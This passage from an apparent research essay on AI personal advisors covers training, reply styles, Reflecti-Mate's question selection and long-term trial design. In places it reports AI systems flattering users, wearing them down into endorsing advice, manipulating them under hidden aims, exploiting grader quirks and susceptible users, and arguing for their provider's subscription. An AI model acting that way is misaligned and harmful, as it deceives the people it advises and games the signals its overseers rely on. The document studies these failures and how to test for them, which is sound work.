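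A provider can make it harder for the advisor to manufacture endorsement. Before the woman reads any advice, the system could ask her what would make it good, and the later survey could ask about that standard. She might write, "It should help me find out what I'd be giving up." The advisor shouldn't bring up the decision in the meantime unless she does, and someone other than the advisor should run the survey. If her earlier standard and later verdict agree, the provider has fairly good evidence. If they conflict, she may have learned something or the advisor may have worn her down, so the provider shouldn't train on the case.

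### Written principles as a limit on approval

A provider can also have another model judge replies against a written standard and reward those that meet it, as Anthropic did to make Claude flatter users less when discussing relationships. Unlike the user, the judge has no stake in the dispute, and it can penalize an omission that the user would never notice. A published standard is also easier to criticize than a million user ratings.

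The principles have to affect the reward. OpenAI already had its Model Spec when it released the flattering update, but it taught the model to apply those principles partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The principles also have to be specific. "Helpful, honest and harmless" did not stop the preference model in Anthropic's test from choosing disempowering replies, so the standard should say, for example, that the advisor must not judge someone's husband after hearing only one side.

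Judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Sharma's team found that their automatic grader sometimes rated otherwise identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase like "but you know best." A model trained on that grader might learn to add a polite disclaimer to the same verdicts. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a veto based on constitution-like principles did not clearly improve on the other filters. The provider also still has the influence that comes from writing the principles.

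A product can follow its designer's standard and still be pleasant to use. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of a social feed that ranked constructive posts higher and ranked probably toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much. An advisor might lose more goodwill, because hearing an unwelcome question about one's family is more personal than reading a feed.

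It is probably best to use principles to rule out unacceptable replies, and approval only to choose among the rest. Han and colleagues suggest something similar for their hearts, which would count only when a reply also scored high on helpfulness. Under a simple weighted sum, enough charm can make up for bad advice. If the principles required any reply about a job offer to bring up the values the user had stated herself, reply A would fail and get no reward, despite its 80 percent approval.

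## Conducting a conversation that leaves the judgment with the user

Training can make an advisor mention the woman's stated values, but the advisor still has to decide in each reply how much of the thinking to do for her. If she asks about the promotion, it could give a verdict, lay out her options or ask her a question. Much also depends on how she words her question.

### Asking for verdicts

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues sorted personal questions into four tasks. For each, a person can treat the AI as an *oracle* that supplies the interpretation, judgment, decision or text, or ask it for help producing her own. The examples below adapt the paper's to the promotion.

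| Task | Oracle role | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my husband upset about the job?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons he might have gone quiet?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Was I wrong to miss the birthday dinner?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see it?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I take the promotion?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and where could each one lead?" |
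| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write an email accepting the job." | Editor: "Here's my draft. Make it warmer." |

An oracle question isn't necessarily a mistake. People have always asked their friends "Should I?", and the typology covers only how someone asks, not whether she follows the answer. In two public collections of chats, more than 90 percent of the personal questions about understanding and judging were oracle questions, as were about half of those about choosing and writing.

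Requests for decisions and interpretations are also becoming more common. Fifty-two people donated 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Over that time, they made more of these requests and asked for fewer lists of options. The models changed during the same years, so the trend may not be entirely due to the users.

Only 12 of these 52 people correctly named the role they used most. As a group they ranked deliberator second, but it was second to last in their data. After seeing a report on their messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" An advisor could offer its users the same kind of report, though nobody has tested whether it changes what they do.

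People ask an AI for verdicts more often than they ask a person. In an experiment, 520 people discussed an upcoming decision of their own with a partner they believed to be either an AI or another participant. They asked for a verdict, an interpretation or a text in 20.0 percent of their messages to the AI and 11.1 percent of their messages to the supposed human. The supposed human was a language model playing a person, so its style may explain part of the gap.

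Cheng and colleagues analyzed 95,405 messages from 1,015 people who had used one of three chatbots for three weeks. Oracle messages made up 5.4 percent of messages to a chatbot that flattered its users, 5.5 percent to one that contradicted them and 4.4 percent to one that did neither. Users of the flattering chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret their lives, while users of the contradicting one increasingly asked it for moral verdicts. The differences are small, but they suggest that making an advisor argue more won't stop people from treating it as an authority.

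Changing an advisor's instructions might help it leave the judgment with the user. Models gave fewer verdicts when their prompt included the user's wish to figure the matter out herself. When they had to infer her goal, the commercial models inferred about half the time that she wanted a fast answer. In a separate test, 200 people initially preferred replies that gave verdicts, but preferred the alternatives when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation."

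Even a verdict can help someone think. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips in which people's feelings about the result reflected what they already wanted. A chatbot's answer can work the same way, but unlike a coin flip, it can come with persuasive reasons that may sway the user.

### How Reflecti-Mate chooses its questions

An advisor that asks questions needs a way to choose them. If someone writes mostly about salary, a system that follows their lead will ask about salary. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for people facing major decisions that instead uses its user model to find what the person has left out.

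The user first writes down her thoughts about the decision without help. A language model then separates her main thoughts from the reasons or details that support them. It labels each main thought as internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people), experiential (past experience) or other.

The system next measures how much attention each category has received. A thought $i$ with $|E_i|$ elaborations has depth $D_i = 1 + |E_i|$. If category $k$ contains $B_k$ thoughts, its total attention $S_k$ and average depth $\bar D_k$ are

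$$S_k = \sum_{i \in k} D_i, \qquad \bar D_k = \frac{S_k}{B_k}.$$

Suppose the woman mentions the salary with two supporting details, the six o'clock calls with one, and the size of the team with none. All three are external thoughts, so the external category has $S = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ and an average depth of 2. She also says she feels guilty about the birthday dinner but doesn't elaborate, so the internal category has $S = 1$ and an average depth of 1. She says nothing about past experience, so that scores 0.

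At each turn, the system chooses at random, with fixed odds, between broadening her thinking and deepening it. To broaden it, the system asks a prepared question about the most neglected category. Here it would ask about her experiences related to the decision, and she might remember how her last promotion went. To deepen it, the system picks a thought she has barely developed and has the language model write a follow-up, such as "You said you feel guilty about the birthday dinner. What bothers you most about it?" It then uses her answer to update the scores. It gives lower priority to thoughts that drew only short replies and is meant to allow for the possibility that she left something out on purpose.

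This profile doesn't require a history of her habits, and it works against the narrowing that a memory profile can cause. But it doesn't show whether a neglected category matters. A person may have good reason to list six thoughts about money and none about gut feelings.

Tarvirdians and colleagues tested Reflecti-Mate with 128 people who were facing decisions such as quitting a job or having a child. Half used it, and the others used a chatbot with the same language model and instructions to broaden and deepen their thinking, but no profile. Each conversation lasted at least ten turns, and neither chatbot gave advice.

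Seventy-two percent of Reflecti-Mate users agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut," compared with 44 percent of those who used an ordinary chatbot. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions helped them elaborate (72 and 79 percent). The researchers also counted words associated with analysis, emotion and intuition. The ordinary chatbot moved its users toward analytical language, including those who had begun by writing mostly about their feelings. Reflecti-Mate users generally kept their original emphasis and added the kinds of language that had been missing.

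A person who has to answer "What emotions come up?" will naturally use emotional words, so the word counts are less impressive than they seem. Better questions could also explain part of the result, because the researchers wrote and reviewed the broadening questions in advance, while the ordinary chatbot made up all of its own. The study didn't track anyone's decision, but it does show that telling a small language model to be broad may not be enough, and that a short list of good questions could be an easy improvement.

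### Five principles and six journaling apps

Questions are only one part of a conversation that supports reflection. In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew on Aristotle and phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, to propose five principles for AI that helps people reflect. They define reflective agency as the capacity to interpret one's own experiences autonomously, which doesn't include revising one's values or acting on them. They then examined six apps, mostly for journaling, and found tensions between leaving users free and guiding them.

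| Principle | What the system should do | Tension in the apps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | Let the user begin the reflection and decide what it means | Day One leaves the start to the user, who may not know where to begin. Mindsera offers prompts and summaries such as "25% stress and 75% frustration." |
| Calibrated responsiveness | Give more or less guidance as the user's state changes | Replika adapts to mood but can misread it. Wysa's structured messages are consistent but can miss a change. |
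| Reflective ambiguity | Keep several interpretations open | Mindsera and Rosebud summarize an entry at once, before the user has reread it. |
| Transparency of mediation | Show that it is an AI and how it reached its output | Rosebud doesn't explain its suggestions. Inside the app, Wysa reveals that it is an AI only when asked. |
| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | Connect the present with the past and support growth by the user's own values | Mindsera tracks recurring topics. Wysa keeps sessions separate and by default answers continuing stress with a gratitude list. |

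In a survey of 20 people who had used such apps, 16 wanted to start reflection mostly or always by themselves. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. Fifteen rated AI that expanded on their entries as very helpful, compared with ten for AI that condensed them. Respondents also wanted more guidance when they were sad or anxious. A sample of 20 can only suggest what users in general want. The wish for guidance in distress is also hard to design for, because distressed people may be easier to sway. The advisor could break the problem into smaller steps and leave the conclusions to the user.

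The principle of internal origination is too strict if it means that every insight must come from the user. A friend who had noticed the woman's late evenings would be right to bring them up, and the last principle calls for connecting the present and the past.

### When help feels like a takeover

Personalized text can leave people feeling that their work is less their own. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two articles and write an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. For the personalized group, the AI drew only on passages that the writer had highlighted, while for the other group it drew on the full articles. Unedited AI text made up 92 percent of the personalized group's essays and 71 percent of the others'. On seven-point scales, the personalized group also reported less ownership (3.72 against 4.80) and less autonomy (4.39 against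 5.38).

The personalized group had highlighted 45 percent of the reading, compared with 5 percent in the other group. Qin and colleagues think these writers were no longer highlighting to understand the articles and were "feeding the AI" instead. Writing an essay is very different from making a life decision, and this kind of personalization was unusual. But a user who knows that her advisor keeps a profile could make the same shift, and describe her week to get better advice instead of thinking about it.

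Rewriting a person's account of their life is more intrusive. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person with a more constructive outlook. Negative feelings fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, but the writers' sense of ownership of the text fell by 1.93. The new version also felt 1.29 points less true to the writer's current self and 0.61 points truer to the self they aspired to be.

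Some participants liked hearing encouragement in their own voice. Others objected, and one asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another said the AI had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep." Several preferred to be addressed as "you" or to choose among several versions. People naturally feel less ownership of a text that something else has rewritten, and the study had no comparison group, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The complaints are still useful to a designer, because an advisor that says "I am learning to accept my ambition" as if the woman were speaking has picked an aspiration for her and presented it as a fact about her.

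### When questions are the wrong help

But people come to an advisor for advice, and ten participants in the Reflecti-Mate study were frustrated to get only questions. Questions can also be patronizing, since they may imply that the user hasn't thought about her own life.

A trial of career reflection suggests that persistent questioning can do some harm. For four days, people either talked with a GPT-4o chatbot or answered nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of two studies, which 224 people completed, chatbot users ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*.

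The chatbot was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The praise wasn't linked to any outcome, but pressure to decide was. The survey asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. This may be partly because doubtful people hesitate more, which prompts the chatbot to ask again. Doubt can also be healthy if the plan was a bad one. Still, Nepal and colleagues sensibly recommend limiting how often an advisor asks for a decision and letting people decline to make one. The trial also suggests that a page of written questions, which costs almost nothing, may work as well as a chatbot.

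Some users benefit more from questions than others. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reviews evidence that making people reason before they see an AI's answer is most helpful to those who enjoy thinking hard. Experts may find the delay tedious, and anyone may start to answer a repeated prompt without thinking. People who reflect only when a system prompts them may even lose the habit of reflecting on their own. De Jong was writing about professional work, but losing that habit would be a serious problem for users of an advisor meant to build skill through questions.

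Withholding an answer also affects people differently, and can leave some feeling respected and others abandoned. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people an AI that advised them on either all or only some of their personal finance decisions. When the advice was selective, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of it, apparently because they had less to reconcile with their own views, while those who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. However, accepting advice isn't the same as benefiting from it, and the promotion has no correct answer, whereas a finance problem may.

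The user should therefore control the pace. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) scored 134 interactive systems on seven qualities that support reflection. Systems that let people set the pace scored markedly higher, though this may be partly because control over pace was one of the seven qualities. A simpler reason to give users this control is that people are less likely to resent friction they asked for.

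### When to answer, ask or send her to someone else

An advisor should answer directly when a question is factual, such as how much notice a contract requires, or when delay could do harm. If a user describes chest pain, it should tell them to call an ambulance before saying anything else. It should also give an opinion when the user has thought the matter through and wants one, and state its main reason and what would change that opinion.

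The advisor should ask a question when only the user knows the answer and different answers would lead to different advice. "How many evenings would the new job take?" meets both conditions, but "How does that make you feel?" often doesn't. The advisor should ask one question at a time and offer something useful with it, so that a user who ignores the question still gets some help. It can ask more questions about a decision that is hard to undo than about one the user can reverse next week. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting people switch between questions and advice, and the advisor should mention this option early.

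The advisor should send the woman to other people when they have the missing facts or will live with the result. Her manager knows whether the six o'clock calls could move, and her family knows what her evenings mean to them. Questions about a contract or an illness may need a lawyer or a doctor. Asking the same question repeatedly is another sign that she should talk to someone else. Cheng and colleagues warn that a chatbot that will keep analyzing a situation forever may encourage people to brood on it. If she has asked about the job four times since Monday without learning anything new, another conversation with the advisor is unlikely to help.

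Some users have nobody to ask, and others live with someone who is a danger to them. The advisor should therefore ask a user whether there is someone she trusts before suggesting that she talk to her husband. It should also help her prepare for the conversation, or the suggestion will sound like a way of getting rid of her.

### Two replies about the promotion

The woman writes that her employer wants an answer by Friday and asks whether she should take the job. Each of the first two columns below is a complete reply, read from top to bottom.

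| Reply that decides for her | Reply that leaves the judgment with her | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, take it. You're ready for this." | "I wouldn't answer until you know the hours. You have until Friday, so you could ask tomorrow." | A verdict becomes a definite next step. |
| "You've always put your career first." | "Last spring you told me that evenings are for family. You've also said that you want to run a department one day." | Her own words, on both sides, replace a guess about her character. |
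| "You work late because you love what you do." | "Your calendar shows you working late on about 60 percent of evenings. That could be the six o'clock calls, or you may enjoy the work." | She gets a figure and two readings of it, either of which she can reject. |
| "Your family will adjust." | "Your family would live with the new hours too, and I only know them through you. It's worth asking them." | The advisor stops predicting what people it has never heard from will feel. |
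| "Here's your email: 'I'm thrilled to accept. I've always wanted to lead a team.'" | "I can help you word the questions for your boss, or look over your draft once you've decided." | The ghost-writer becomes an editor. |
| "Shall I send it?" | "If the hours stayed as they are now, would you want the job?" | Her answer could change the advice. |

The second reply is longer and would probably earn fewer thumbs-up. It isn't neutral either, because it puts the hours first, and a woman who cared mainly about the work itself might find them irrelevant. But she can see what the advisor chose to mention and object to it.

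She might also write back, "I'm tired of thinking about this. Just tell me." The advisor should then answer her instead of asking another question. It could say, "I'd take it if your boss agrees to move the six o'clock calls, and turn it down if not. You've told me that the job and your evenings both matter, and moving the calls might let you have both. I may be giving the evenings too much weight." She can follow this advice, or she may notice as she reads it that she hopes her boss will say no.

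## Testing whether the advisor helps

To find out whether leaving a decision to the user helps, a designer has to follow people for weeks after the conversation. A reply that does this reads better than one that decides for the user, but that doesn't show that it helps. Only a few studies have followed people for that long, and most of them measured how people felt rather than how well they decided.

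### The UK AI Security Institute trial

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups of about 250. In eight groups, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen subject, but it had access to the person's demographic details, questionnaire results and answers in only four of them. The researchers also varied how strongly its instructions stressed safety and concrete steps, which had no clear effect on whether people followed the advice. The ninth group, the control, talked with GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

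About 95 percent of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice (77.7 percent with personalization and 73.6 percent without). They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. In the control group, 59.5 percent said they had followed advice, because GPT-4o makes suggestions even in conversations about hobbies.

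The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety to sleep, into one well-being score and measured how much each person's score had changed from their starting point.

| Comparison | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobbies, right after the talk | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Personal advice against hobbies, 2–3 weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
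| Personalized against non-personalized advice, 2–3 weeks later | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Personalized advice against hobbies, 2–3 weeks later | About 0 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about one, so all these differences are small. Discussing a problem once with GPT-4o did no more for people's general well-being than discussing a hobby. Personalized advice did slightly better than impersonal advice, and the researchers think this is because personalization offset the discomfort of dwelling on a problem.

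AI advice may still be useful despite this null result. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have done without one. The score also covers things like sleep and physical symptoms, which good advice about a difficult conversation may not affect. And well-being is a poor test of a decision, at least in the short run. If the woman turns down a job she wanted, she may feel worse for a month even if she decided well.

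The trial also provides little evidence about an advisor with a long memory, because its personalization came from forms that people had just filled in. It doesn't establish that unfiltered advice is safe either, because a second model checked every reply and replaced potentially harmful ones, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't. But this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may only mean that people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better anyway.

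### Why other studies look more favorable

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a trial of Flourish, a wellness app whose chatbot asks about users' moods and suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment. At three US colleges, 486 undergraduates either used the app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. App users ended with more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations, and gained more in belonging and resilience. The trial detected no change in negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

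Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. The choice of control group matters more than these conflicts. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the benefit may come from the attention the app users received or from their expectation of feeling better. Luettgau and colleagues' control group also used a chatbot, which makes a benefit harder to show. The Flourish study also measured about 15 outcomes, and several of the positive results only narrowly reached statistical significance.

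AI does well when people judge advice by reading it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Teachers, counselors, fitness coaches and others experienced in giving advice compared the forum's top-voted replies with replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which was which. They ranked both models' replies above the best human reply, by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit.

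But the raters only predicted long-term benefit, and nobody checked what happened to the people who had asked for advice. These raters thought more highly of GPT-4o than of GPT-5, yet in the UK trial, advice from GPT-4o did no better than a chat about hobbies.

### Why the easy measures mislead

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, but people can be satisfied with advice that works against them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested agents with hidden manipulative aims. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants found these agents helpful, compared with 87 to 98 percent for a neutral agent, so a provider that knew only that 87 percent of users found its advisor helpful would have no reason to investigate.

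*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the three-week experiment whose chat logs Cheng and colleagues later analyzed. Users of the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. They also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and showed no gain in intellectual humility. In a separate test, 54.6 percent of people who tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots chose to continue with the flattering one.

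Engagement can rise even as people enjoy an advisor less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, then had 2,028 UK adults talk to it every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, users of the warm versions grew sadder about conversations ending. Nearly a quarter of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions didn't improve users' emotional or social health, so people may return to an advisor because they are attached to it rather than because it helps them.

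Asking people whether they feel in control seems closer to measuring reflective agency, but it can miss one-sided influence. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues asked 192 young adults to name a real decision between two options. Some then talked with an AI avatar that portrayed them 30 years older and happy to have chosen the second option. Afterward, they reported a greater sense of agency and less inner conflict than before, even though they had heard only one side. Fifteen percent of them switched to the avatar's option, compared with 5 percent of a control group, a gap that could be chance. Changes in reported agency didn't differ significantly between groups, including those who heard both sides.

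Results can also depend on when they are measured. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The groups reported similar autonomy when the two weeks ended. Two weeks later, after everyone could use AI again, the two-week group reported more autonomy and competence than the one-day group. The autonomy result is borderline and could be a fluke, but people may also need time to notice what they had handed over to AI.

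### Tests before release

Before release, a designer can test the advisor on invented users, which is cheap and puts nobody at risk. The tests should cover the whole product, including its memory search and hidden instructions. The designer should decide what counts as a failure before seeing any results, and ask each question many times because the replies vary.

Comparing replies with memory on and off shows that a profile changed them, and swapping in another person's profile helps show why. Suppose the advisor recommends accepting the promotion in 50 percent of replies with memory off and 80 percent with the woman's profile. The designer then tries 20 invented profiles, half describing people devoted to their work and half describing people devoted to their homes. If the rate stays near 80 percent for both kinds, the content of the profile isn't causing the change. The advisor has probably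 just become more enthusiastic because it has a profile.

If the rate instead stays high for the first kind and drops for the second, the content matters, and the designer can delete the woman's entries one at a time to see which ones change the advice. The advice should depend on "Evenings are for family" but not on an unconfirmed guess like "puts career first". The swapped profiles must be fictional, since using a real customer's profile would expose it.

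To test whether the advisor just agrees with the user, the designer can change one sentence of a dilemma from "I'm leaning toward taking the job" to "I'm leaning toward turning it down." The verdict may reasonably shift a little, because the user's leaning is evidence of what she wants, but the considerations should stay the same. If the advisor leaves out the lost evenings when she leans toward the job and the salary when she leans against it, it is giving her only the arguments for what she already favors. If the dilemma is a quarrel between spouses, the designer can also ask about it from the other spouse's side, and the advisor fails if it tells both that they were right.

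Other probes should cover choices where the provider's interests may conflict with the user's, such as whether to cancel her subscription, use the advisor less, delete its memory or see a human counselor instead. The designer can ask similar questions about a gym or a streaming service and compare how hard the advisor argues for staying. Some of the invented users should seem lonely or dependent, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback exploited only the 2 percent of users who were susceptible.

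### A trial after release

To learn how the advisor affects real people over months, the provider needs a randomized trial, preferably run by outsiders, because tests with invented users can't show this. The trial should recruit new users who face a real decision and assign each to the advisor with memory, the same advisor without memory, or a page of written questions with no AI. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of memory, and comparing them with the third shows whether the advisor is better than a nearly free alternative.

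Participants will usually know whether their advisor has a memory. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot remembered them rated its memory at 84 out of 100, while people whose chatbot didn't rated it at 33. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, users noticed and liked that the chatbot remembered data from their wearable devices, and a participant with a different version wished for "longitudinal memory." People who know they have the better-sounding product may rate everything more highly, so the trial should rely mainly on what people do and on raters who don't know which version each participant had.

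Participants would first write down, without help, the options they see, what matters to them and what would make the advice good. They would then spend eight weeks using what they were assigned.

**Delayed endorsement.** After three weeks, and again after three months, the researchers would ask each person whether the advice met the standard that person wrote at the start. Because an advisor can persuade people to endorse its advice, the researchers would also need to use the other three measures.

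**The range of options considered.** Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave one group an AI-generated third option, such as becoming a bioengineering professor for someone torn between medicine and engineering. Eight of the 40 people in that group chose a third option, compared with one of 37 in the control group. Their choices widened, but an avatar had also promoted the new option to them. A better measure is how many options and reasons people can list on their own, including the best reasons against their choice.

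**The match between actions and stated values.** Suppose the woman aims to work late no more than two evenings a week but works late on three. The gap is one evening. If she later says three is fine, the gap closes although she still works late just as often. The researchers should therefore report the gap from both her original aim and her current one. People also change their aims for good reasons, but random assignment should make such changes about equally common in every group. If people whose advisor has a memory shift their aims toward their habits more often than others do, the memory is probably responsible.

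After the eight weeks, everyone would go two weeks without AI and then work through a new dilemma, still without AI. If the advisor has strengthened its users' judgment, they should do at least as well as people who had only the written questions. If they do worse, they probably depend on it. Raters could score how many options people consider, whether they notice missing facts and whether they can explain their choice in terms of their own values.

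The raters should accept "I don't know yet" as a good answer. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when no money was at stake, people suspended judgment 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. An advisor that makes its users more decisive may only be making them less willing to admit doubt.

Zhao and colleagues found that such a break is feasible but hard to enforce. Their browser extension blocked 36 AI services, yet 19 percent of those who finished the two-week version used AI anyway or said they had. Only 74 percent of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86 percent of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. A trial should pay every group the same, since unequal dropout can create a difference between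 groups that started out alike.

The two-week group also met more people in person and felt slightly less lonely, so the trial should record whom people consulted about their decisions. If an advisor helps the woman think but replaces her talks with her husband, none of the four outcomes would measure that loss.

### How many people the trial needs

Effects in this field are small. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 54th. One person would hardly notice that, but it matters in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

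The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The value $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ gives the trial 80 percent *power*, meaning that it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. With $d = 0.1$,

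$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570.$$

A trial with three groups needs about 4,710 people in total. If a fifth of recruits drop out, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, it has to recruit nearly 5,900.

Because $d$ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. A trial designed to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations needs only about 175 people per group, so researchers often settle for that. Akbulut and colleagues planned their five-day study around an effect of 0.3. They found no significant effect of memory on users' confidence in their own abilities, but they estimated a drop of 0.09, and their study was too small to distinguish such a drop from zero. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal sample-size calculation. They had about 1,000 people per group, but would have needed about 1,700 to detect the difference they found, between 73.6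 and 77.7 percent, with 80 percent power.

Measuring people at the start can reduce the number of participants needed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the starting score multiplies $n$ by $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, leaving about 800 per group. This works for the number of options a person lists but not for delayed endorsement, which can't be measured before the person has received advice.

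Testing several outcomes again raises the number of participants needed. With four independent outcomes and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, a useless advisor would appear to have an effect on at least one of them 19 percent of the time. A strict correction requires about 2,230 people per group. Naming one main outcome in advance requires fewer people. The best choice is the decisions people make without the advisor, because they come closest to measuring reflective agency and the advisor isn't there to influence them.

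Even a trial this large could miss serious harm to a few people. If 2 percent of users ended up a full standard deviation worse off and the rest were unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group. The researchers should recruit extra people who are isolated or distressed, with safeguards to protect them, and look at the worst outcomes as well as the average.

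### Signs of failure and what to do

A provider that has already launched a popular product will be tempted to explain away a bad result, so it should commit in advance to how it will respond.

| Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Any profile, even a stranger's, makes the advice more enthusiastic | Delay release and rewrite the instruction to personalize |
| The considerations change when the user's leaning is reversed | Delay release, then retrain the advisor to give both sides the same list |
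| The advisor argues harder for its own subscription than for a gym's | Find the instruction or reward responsible, remove it and have an outsider repeat the test |
| Users approve at once but don't endorse the advice later | Stop training on immediate approval |
| Users list fewer options than people with written questions | Have the advisor ask for the user's own options before it offers any |
| Users' aims drift toward their habits | Stop the system from revising stated values, and show users the dated originals |
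| Users decide worse once the advisor is gone | Make questions and practice the default, and turn off reminders to return |
| A small group gets much worse | Turn off memory for similar users, offer them human help and tell them why |

None of these signs is conclusive. Users who decide worse during the break may only be missing a familiar tool, like someone who has lost a calculator. A second break a few months later would show whether they recover. The provider should still act on the first result if the remedy is easy.

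If the advisor with memory does no better than the one without it, the provider has little reason to keep a detailed record of people's lives and should turn memory off by default.

### Privacy and consent

Researchers running a long trial see the same intimate material that the advisor collects, as well as participants' surveys and calendars. To enforce their ban, Zhao and colleagues checked participants' lists of recent ChatGPT conversations from all their devices. People who volunteer for such monitoring may care less about privacy than most users, so the results may not apply to users who care more.

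The trial can often collect less personal data. It needs only the number of the woman's late evenings, so her phone could count them and send the total instead of her calendar. Luettgau and colleagues kept chat logs only in their own secure storage and told people this before they agreed to take part. Akbulut and colleagues explained the study's purpose to everyone at the end and let them have their data permanently removed, which one person did.

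Researchers should ask for consent to the experiment separately, because accepting an app's terms of service doesn't cover it. They should tell participants that chance decides which version they get, that they will lose access for two weeks, and who will read their answers. Researchers may need to withhold exactly what they are testing, since people who know that a study is about dependence may try to seem independent, but they should explain it afterward. They should also ask for consent again every month or two, because someone who agreed while choosing between job offers may feel differently once she is writing about her marriage.

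The participant's husband and daughter appear throughout her conversations, though they never agreed to be part of the trial. The researchers should remove names and identifying details before anyone reads the transcripts, and should avoid studying the relatives. The provider should get only the results, and shouldn't use the trial's data for training or advertising.

The break from the advisor also needs safeguards, because some participants will have come to rely on the advisor, possibly because of the trial. Researchers should tell them about the break weeks ahead, give them a person to contact, and let them end the break early without losing their pay.
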